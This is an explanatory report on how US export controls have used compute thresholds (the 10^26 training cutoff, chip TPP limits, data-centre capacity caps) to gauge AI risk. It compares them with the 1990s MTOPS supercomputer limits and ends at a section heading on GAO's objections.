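# Compute thresholds in AI export controls: can a fixed training-compute cutoff indicate risk?

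## What is a training-compute cutoff, and what has it to do with chips?

A training-compute cutoff is a number of arithmetic operations set in a rule. The developer counts the operations its computers performed while training an AI model, and if the total passes the cutoff, a legal duty or restriction applies. The United States adopted one for exports in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, put a control on models whose training took 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) or more. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger package that BIS never enforced and repealed in November 2026. The rule that repealed it has its own cutoff, on the computing capacity of data centres.

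Export controls on AI chips are older than either rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, dates them from October 2022 and says they aim to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Chip controls limit how many operations a developer can put into training, and a training cutoff is a threshold on the number used. Training runs on chips, so anyone who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they ran can estimate that number.

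### Training, weights and inference

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model a piece of data, such as a sentence with the next word missing, compares the model's output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For large models, it repeats this across trillions of words. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. This is why an export agency might want to control weights much as it controls a machine or a blueprint. Some developers publish the file (open weights) and others keep it private (closed weights). The January 2025 control covered only closed weights.

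Inference is running a finished model. When a user types a question, the chips do arithmetic with the model's weights to produce an answer. One answer takes far fewer operations than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that all the answers from a widely used model can together take several orders of magnitude more compute than its training. Training cutoffs don't count inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing training-compute regimes, found none that attaches an obligation to inference.

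It is not obvious where training ends. Developers usually begin with pre-training, one long run over broad data, and then fine-tune the model in smaller runs to teach it particular skills or behavior. In a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Developers have since put much more computation into the later stages, so that argument is now weaker. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for the EU's AI Act, wants nearly everything counted for models near the Act's cutoff of 10^25. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100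 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. But when a smaller model learns from a "parent" model, a technique called distillation, the guidelines leave out the computation used to train the parent. Two developers following different conventions could therefore honestly report quite different totals for the same model.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures how many operations are performed per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second.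 Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The two units are easy to confuse, and both appear in proposals for regulating AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight proposals for international agreements. Four give numbers, and three of those set one limit on total training compute and another on hardware speed.

For language models there is a short formula for training compute that needs no knowledge of the chips:

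C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting a token again each time it is used. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, it multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single cells, also counts about two operations per parameter for the forward pass and about three times that for training as a whole.

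One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 1,300 times larger. A model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The formula is an approximation. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of training, the multiplier is typically between 5 and 8, and 6 is the usual choice. The formula also assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For those, N must count only the active parameters, or the estimate will be far too high. The European Commission allows developers an error of 30% either way. A developer that reports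 8 × 10^24 FLOP, under the European threshold, might therefore have a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25, just over it.

### How fast is a chip?

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. For the H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, NVIDIA (2024) lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That speed is "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros, and the datasheet notes that speeds are half as high without it. TPP is calculated from the speed for ordinary dense arithmetic, which is about 989 trillion operations per second.

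989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 also works with 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed. Its TPP stays the same because the bit length is halved. TPP multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot change a chip's rating by quoting its speed in a shorter format. Under the export regulations, in the copy on CustomsMobile, applicants calculate the TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each one.

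### From chips to training compute

The conversion from hardware to training compute is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, is the difficult term to estimate. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) measured 44% to 52% of peak on A100s, depending on model size. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives 30% as a baseline that is often reasonable, and the European Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

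Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 30 days, using H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 peaks at 989 × 10^12 operations per second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, each chip would therefore complete roughly 10^21 operations. Dividing 10^26 by the unrounded figure gives about 97,500 chips. Over 90 days, the developer would need a third as many. In *OCCAM*'s accounting, more chips can shorten the training time but do not change the estimated number of operations.

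The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions. These are the H100s needed for 10^26 operations in 30 days:

| Share of peak speed achieved | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| 40% | 97,500 | 48,800 |
| 50% | 78,000 | 39,000 |

The number of chips needed differs by a factor of more than three between the top left and the bottom right of the table, although the chip model, deadline and total compute are the same. Most of that difference comes from the number format. TPP corrects for bit length, but a count of operations does not. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach 10^26 with half the chips, though the count does not show whether the two models would be equally good.

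### Three things a rule can cap

A government that wants to limit training compute can set a threshold for individual chips, for clusters or data centres, or for trained models. The AI Diffusion Rule covered all three.

A limit on the chip is the easiest to apply, because an exporter can look up the chip's speed on its datasheet before shipping. BIS rewrote 3A090, the main entry for such chips, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). But a chip limit cannot cap the total number of operations a buyer performs. A buyer with enough slower chips can in principle perform as many operations as a buyer with fewer fast ones, though the slower chips would use more electricity and be harder to connect.

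Capping the data centre deals with that by limiting the combined speed of its chips. BIS's reporting proposal in the Federal Register set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters, the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s, and a threshold of 10^26 operations for models. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at 40% of peak, would reach the model threshold in 29 days.

The data-centre cutoff of November 2026 is much lower. As Morrison Foerster explain, chips need a licence if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 758 H100s. At 40% of peak, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, and would perform a little under 10^25 in one year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's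 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the target as computing power usable for "training or running" advanced models. A cutoff of 758 chips makes more sense as a limit on running models, or on training smaller ones, than as a way to catch a single training run at the old 10^26 mark. This cutoff also covers inference, if only because a cap on capacity applies whatever the chips are doing.

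A cap on the trained model is closest to what worries governments, but it is the hardest to check. The number of operations used in training is in the developer's records and can't be read from the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on figures reported by companies, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Enforcing the cap also means controlling a file once the model exists.

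### The cutoff as a test

Whatever it applies to, a cutoff works like a medical screening test, using something easy to measure to detect something hard to observe. It can catch a harmless model (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Lowering the cutoff reduces false negatives but produces more false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both at once requires a better measure.

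BIS evidently expected its data-centre cutoff to produce some false positives. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. These systems can occupy many advanced chips, so a test of capacity alone would have caught them. The agency therefore added a second test based on use.

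How much an error matters depends on what the cutoff triggers. Under the 2024 reporting proposal, a company over the cutoff would have had to notify BIS and answer questions. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together and thought that at most 15 companies were over the cutoff, so a false positive would have meant some extra paperwork. Under an export control, a false positive can block a sale or a customer's access to a model. Heim and Koessler defend compute cutoffs mainly for uses where an error has minor consequences. They recommend the cutoff as an "initial filter" that brings a model to a regulator's attention, after which closer evaluation should settle what restrictions it needs. They also accept precautionary restrictions based on compute, provided that the regulator can lift them later. An export licence requirement can work as an initial filter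 if officials examine each application, but much less so if they refuse nearly all of them.

Using a training-compute cutoff to indicate risk assumes that more compute means more capability, that is, a greater ability to carry out real tasks, and that more capability means more danger. Researchers have measured the link from compute to capability in what are called scaling laws. The link from capability to danger is harder to measure because it depends on who uses a model, for what, and against what defences. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. It is cruder for risk because it relies on both links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the models above a cutoff are highly capable, that a quarter of those could help someone do serious harm, and that the rest are harmless. Then only 20% of the models above the cutoff are dangerous.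 The real percentages are not yet known because there is no agreed list of dangerous models to check a cutoff against.

### Danger and lead

What counts as an error also depends on the purpose of the control, and American export policy has two purposes. One is to keep dangerous abilities out of an adversary's hands. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists examples including more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The other is to stay ahead of a rival. In the mission statement at the end of its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau commits itself to "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", and Morrison Foerster describe the chip controls as part of a struggle with China that is economic as well as military.

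Governments seldom separate these aims, but whether a cutoff should cover a particular model can depend on which aim it is meant to serve. For example, a model might be superb at designing factories but useless for weapons or hacking. Covering it would be right if the purpose is to preserve a lead, but a mistake if the purpose is to withhold dangerous abilities.

Whether the cutoff should rise or fall over time also depends on its aim. A cutoff meant to guard against danger should be set at the amount of compute where the dangerous ability first appears. It should fall as algorithms become more efficient, because developers then need less training compute to reach the same ability. A cutoff meant to protect a lead should be set near the frontier, above what the rival can already build without help, and should rise as both sides train larger models.

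## Which export rules have used compute cutoffs, and how were the numbers chosen?

American export controls on AI began with a limit on individual chips in October 2022. Later rules added limits for models, countries and data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave reasons for all of these controls but explained the numbers much less often. Some of the cutoffs make sense only when you know which chips were just above or below them.

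| Date | What the government measured | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Speed of a chip and of its links to other chips | 4,800 TPP with 600 GB/s | Replaced in 2023 |
| October 2023 | Speed of a chip, and speed per unit of area | 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 TPP with a density of 5.92 | In force |
| October 2023 | Operations used in training (reporting only) | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 |
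| January 2025 | Operations used in training a closed model | 10^26 | Never enforced, repealed |
| January 2025 | Total chip capacity in a country | 790 million TPP | Never enforced, repealed |
| January 2026 | Speed and memory bandwidth of a chip | Under 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | In force |
| November 2026 | Capacity a data centre supplies to certain companies | 12 million TPP | In force |

### Chip speed, 2022 and 2023

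The October 2022 rule required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. It covered chips with both a processing speed of at least 4,800, in the units that BIS later named TPP, and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, has a TPP of 4,992 and exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s. BIS evidently chose these limits to cover the A100.

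The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, lists the reasons for the earlier rule. China's military and security services could use advanced chips for faster military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for jamming and electronic warfare, weapons design calculations, and mass surveillance. BIS had concluded that "even small quantities" of the chips could benefit these services. On that view, it makes sense to require a licence from the first chip instead of exempting small totals. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes a "chokepoint" strategy in which the earlier rule also restricted chip-making machines, their parts and design software.

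The 2022 rule also set a cutoff for whole facilities. It restricted chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems able to perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

Nvidia soon sold the A800 in China, a chip that kept the A100's arithmetic speed but cut the link speed to 400 GB/s. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so the A800 did not need one. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The main entry now covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more whose density is at least 5.92.

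The density test deals with buyers who combine small chips. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 add up to 4,800, so a limit on TPP alone would let a manufacturer divide a restricted design into three and sell the pieces. A chip with a density of 5.92 would need an area of about 811 square millimetres to reach a TPP of 4,800, close to the size of the A100. The two limits therefore correspond to roughly the same technology at different chip sizes.

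The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also created a lower band, mostly for chips between 2,400 and 4,800 TPP. An exporter could ship many of these to China after notifying BIS 25 days ahead, which gave officials time to object. The 2023 rule extended the controls to more countries, and to companies with headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate. In a press release on later corrections, BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

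### Executive Order 14110 and the first 10^26

Thirteen days after BIS released the 2023 chip rules, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first American measure to impose a duty based on training compute. The order did not restrict exports. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to describe their training plans, say who owned and held the model weights, explain how they protected those weights, and hand over the results of safety tests.

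For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold for models. The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The Commerce Department could replace all of these interim numbers. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal kept the general model threshold and the cluster threshold.

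The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A developer would have needed to use about five times as much before the reporting requirement applied.

One provision came close to treating the compute threshold as a measure of danger. It covered foreign customers who rent American cloud computers to train models that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce set better criteria, the order presumed that a model had this potential if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold, and it required no test of whether the model could help with hacking.

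President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had not yet made its reporting proposal final.

### A licence for model weights

By then BIS had used the same number in a much stricter rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, published in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule added an entry to the export control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, though an exception covered many transfers within a group of allies.

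BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It cited research finding that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute used in training. It described a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". This is a substantial condition, because developers change their architectures and methods all the time. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and committed to considering them. Its claim was also only about performance, so showing that a model is dangerous would take a separate argument.

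BIS explained its choice of 10^26 operations by arguing that models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Experts across the government agreed that the next generation, at about 10^26, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. BIS's examples were chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

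The first of these points was the main reason for the number. BIS acknowledged that models below the cutoff had already "shown concerning capabilities", but it didn't control them because a control would have come too late. It therefore set the cutoff where it thought it could still control a model. The claim that danger would also rise sharply at 10^26 was a forecast, and the rule cites no experiment that found such a rise there.

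BIS planned, by default, to refuse applications to export model weights to most countries. It argued that a single leak could be permanent because anyone who obtains the weights can copy them with ordinary computers, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. Yet the rule put no new restriction on customers abroad using a 10^26 model through an API, an online connection to a copy that the developer runs.

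The rule also gave BIS a claim to authority over the weights of closed models that foreign companies trained above the compute threshold, if they used chips subject to American controls. Gibson Dunn thought few closed models of that size would fall outside the rule, since most advanced chips depend on American technology, but doubted that BIS could enforce such claims abroad.

### Open weights and the moving part of the cutoff

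Two exemptions made the control much less fixed than the number 10^26 suggests.

Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, because small research groups could study their safety and small companies could adapt them for purposes such as translation. The government would keep monitoring the risks.

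BIS kept the exemption for open models that someone trained further, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher.

That benchmark figure came from the other exemption, which covered closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when they could download a better one for free. Officials would identify the most capable open model from its scores on several widely used tests, then estimate how many operations it took to train a model that good. A closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt.

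In effect, the cutoff was 10^26 operations or the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If that compute had been estimated at 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have exceeded the nominal cutoff but not been controlled. The allowance for further training of open models would have risen to 7.5 × 10^25.

The rule used a capability test to adjust a compute cutoff, so every strong open release could have raised the cutoff. Gibson Dunn also expected BIS to raise the 10^26 figure itself over time. Raising the cutoff as open models improve fits the aim of protecting a lead better than the aim of containing danger. An open model that could help someone build a weapon would have raised the cutoff for closed models with the same ability, even though the ability was just as dangerous as before.

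### Quotas for countries and data centres

The other half of the AI Diffusion Rule dealt with chips. Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from particular adversaries. BIS now wanted to stop anyone outside a trusted group from assembling enough chips to train a frontier model, so it needed to limit total quantities.

The AI Diffusion Framework sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could obtain chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries, including China, stayed under the existing near-ban. Most countries fell in between, and each could receive a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States security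 assurances. Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would refuse further licences.

Each buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. BIS considered this well below what frontier training requires.

Companies that accepted strict security conditions could get far more. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a data-centre company that passed government vetting would have its own allowance, separate from its host country's. The allowance rose on a published timetable. BIS based it on the size and expected growth of the clusters needed to train the largest models, and set it about 12 months, "or one generation", behind them.

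All the figures in the timetable are exact multiples of 15,825, which is almost precisely the TPP of an H100. The caps are much easier to read as a count of chips:

| Period | Cap per company in each country (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
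| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

If the caps trailed frontier training needs by 12 months, BIS must have believed that frontier training needed about 120,000 H100s at the start of 2025 and would need about 320,000 a year later. No other number in these rules has a derivation this clear. BIS stopped the timetable at 2027 because it did not want to guess further ahead.

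The timetable also shows that BIS expected frontier models to pass 10^26 operations quickly. A company using the 40,000 H100s allowed under the first cap, at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, could have trained a model to the weight-control threshold in about 73 days. With the 2027 allowance, it would have taken about nine days. The rule scheduled an eightfold increase in the chip cap within two years, but the threshold would stay at 10^26 unless BIS amended it or open models caught up.

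BIS set percentage limits for companies from the allied countries that wanted to build data centres elsewhere. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These limits grow with the company and don't need updating, but they protect a share of the world's computing power and are not based on what any model can do.

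### Non-enforcement and the H200

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and allied governments had protested. BIS said the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier. None of these objections concerned the 10^26 cutoff or how well compute works as a proxy. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

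In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on sales of advanced chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would deny applications for these sales, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

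Their specifications largely explain the limits. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X reaches about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 GB/s, just under both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds them, at about 36,000 TPP and 8,000 GB/s. BIS seems to have chosen the products before it chose the numbers. The easier review is also limited to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

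Memory bandwidth matters mostly for inference. A chip has to read the model's active weights from memory to produce each new token for a single user, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H200 can read 100 gigabytes of weights about 48 times a second. A limit on TPP alone would miss a chip that has modest arithmetic speed but very fast memory and could be excellent for running models.

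BIS attached several conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen its remote users. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to customers in the United States.

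Under that last condition, up to 50,000 H200s could go to China for every 100,000 delivered to American customers, if BIS approved the licences. Fifty thousand H200s provide about as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule had allotted to a middle-tier country for three years. The stated purpose had changed too. BIS wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States, and a limit set as a share of American sales suits that purpose. It would be poorly suited to keeping dangerous models out of an adversary's hands, because the amount allowed to China grows whenever American companies buy more.

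### The 12,000,000 TPP line

All these chip rules left a gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent one in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's note, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export. The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the gap with its 12,000,000 TPP limit on supply to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

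The limit applies only to the capacity supplied to those companies, so an operator with 100,000 chips can rent a few hundred to them without a licence under this provision. Morrison Foerster adds that the total covers "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as one system, and suggests that operators consider keeping these customers' capacity separate. Under the test as the firm describes it, a company could rent from several unconnected data centres and stay under the limit at each one. It would have trouble combining that capacity for one large training run, but could much more easily use it to run models.

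In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, the peak speed of about 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform roughly 9.5 × 10^24 operations, close to 10^25.

A customer just under the limit would need more than two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023. It could train the 3.8-billion-parameter model that the European Commission uses as an example in about three days. It could also run large models for many users. If a model used 100 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, the customer's chips would produce about 375,000 tokens a second even at 10% of their peak speed.

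The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the 12,000,000 volume "significant" in the rule's summary but does not connect it there to a particular model, cluster or danger. Its press release gives no figure. Unlike the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, the number does not correspond to a round number of H100s. It is less than half of what that rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier buyer import each year without a licence.

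A low limit follows from the rule's purpose, which the press release describes as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. Since a Chinese company already needs a licence to import its first advanced chip, strict consistency would put the limit for rented chips near zero. This suggests, though it is an inference, that the 12,000,000 TPP limit is meant to allow ordinary cloud business that BIS does not think worth policing. If so, it reflects the old concern about small quantities in the wrong hands more than the concern about frontier training behind the 2025 caps.

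BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that supplied more than the limit before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for one set of customers and then switch them to another without permission.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on how the chips are used, which an operator can change quickly. A social media company that moved its chips from ranking videos to training a language model would presumably lose the exemption and need a licence above 12,000,000 TPP.

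### What is in force now

The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the country allocations and the worldwide licence requirement. BIS described the repeal as completing the May 2025 decision, and gave no technical argument against 10^26 in its summary. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the rule, an exception for companies that manufacture chips and its claim to authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology.

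Export controls in December 2026 therefore rest on hardware. The 2023 limits on speed and density still define an advanced chip, and exporters need a licence to send one to China and the other countries on BIS's restricted lists. The November rule extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on, with an exception for American companies that file reports. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes includes no change to the January policy on H200-class chips. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to data centres everywhere.

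None of these limits refers to the compute used to train a model. Training-compute cutoffs remain in the EU's AI Act and some American state laws, where they trigger duties for developers. Under the export rules, a company can send a closed model's weights abroad without a 4E091 licence, however much compute was used to train the model, although sanctions and the controls on military and weapons uses still apply.

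## What happened when computers were controlled by a speed limit in the 1990s?

The United States used a single number to control exports of computing power long before AI chips existed. From 1992 a company needed a licence to sell China or Russia a computer rated above a certain speed. The government raised this limit almost a thousandfold in ten years, and in 2006 it stopped using the measure of speed that the limit was based on.

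The limit applied to high-performance computers, the supercomputers and large servers that governments used to design weapons, break codes and forecast the weather. The rules measured a computer's composite theoretical performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated this from the machine's specifications, mainly the number of operations its processors could perform per second, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers. It therefore resembled TPP, the measure in today's chip rules. Exporters could work out the rating without running a program, but officials, manufacturers and academics at a 1997 meeting found that the real performance of delivered machines varied by a factor of two relative to their MTOPS ratings.

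McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, trace the limit through its revisions. These are the levels above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China needed a licence:

| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
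| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

On average, the limit doubled every year. New desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which means many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

The 1996 rule also sorted countries into four tiers, as the AI Diffusion Rule later did with three. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while the rule essentially banned sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier. Military buyers there faced a lower limit than civilian buyers, initially 2,000 MTOPS, until the government merged the two limits in August 2000.

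### When is a limit defensible?

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics*, a study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from researchers at Stanford. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that any such limit depends on three premises: some important security problems cannot be solved properly without powerful computers, some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers can be controlled in practice. If any premise is false, the limit is either pointless or unenforceable.

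The study turned the premises into a test with two bounds. The lower bound is the computing power that a hostile country can get whatever the United States does. This is the power of the best machine that is too common to track or the best machine the country can make or buy elsewhere, whichever is faster. The upper bound is the computing power required by the least demanding military application that needs more than the lower bound. A limit between the bounds covers every application that a control can still affect. If no application needs more than the lower bound, there is no case for a limit.

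In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military applications began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 7,000 would therefore have allowed exports of very few machines useful for these applications, but raising it from 7,000 to 10,000 would have allowed exports of machines suitable for sensors that detect submarines and for making radar images from aircraft. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. The gap they had found was likely to close within about two years, so they recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

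The lower bound rose as ordinary computers improved, while the computing power needed for a given application tended to fall as programmers found better methods. (AI developers have likewise reduced the training compute needed for a given level of ability.) But demanding new applications could still appear, so the list would not necessarily end up empty.

Export controls could no longer block many of the applications people worried about most. A country could design a first-generation nuclear weapon with widely available machines, and codebreakers could divide their work among networked workstations. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Some applications still depended on machines that could be controlled, such as processing radar data aboard an aircraft, where a room full of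 workstations would be too heavy and use too much power.

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military applications, but few that were extremely important, within a hostile country's reach, and dependent on machines that the United States could still control.

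### Clusters

The MTOPS limit applied to individual machines, and the formula could not rate a network. A buyer could therefore import many computers below the limit and connect them into a cluster, in which each computer works on one part of a problem. This is called parallel processing.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, judged the control system ineffective for this reason. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit for China was 28,000. An Indian computing centre on the US government's list of buyers linked to weapons programmes was advertising a design based on clustered workstations. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false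 sense of security".

Still, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was not always as useful as a single machine with that rating. Its processors exchanged data over slower connections, which mattered little for problems made of independent parts but a lot for problems whose parts constantly needed each other's results. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. As late as October 2001, a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not provide capabilities comparable to a stand-alone machine's. Clustering had raised the lower bound a long way for some applications and hardly at all for others, and a single MTOPS figure could not reflect that difference.

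### GAO's objections

GAO accepted that technology was moving quickly, but in report after report it disputed whether the government had worked out the consequences before raising the limit.

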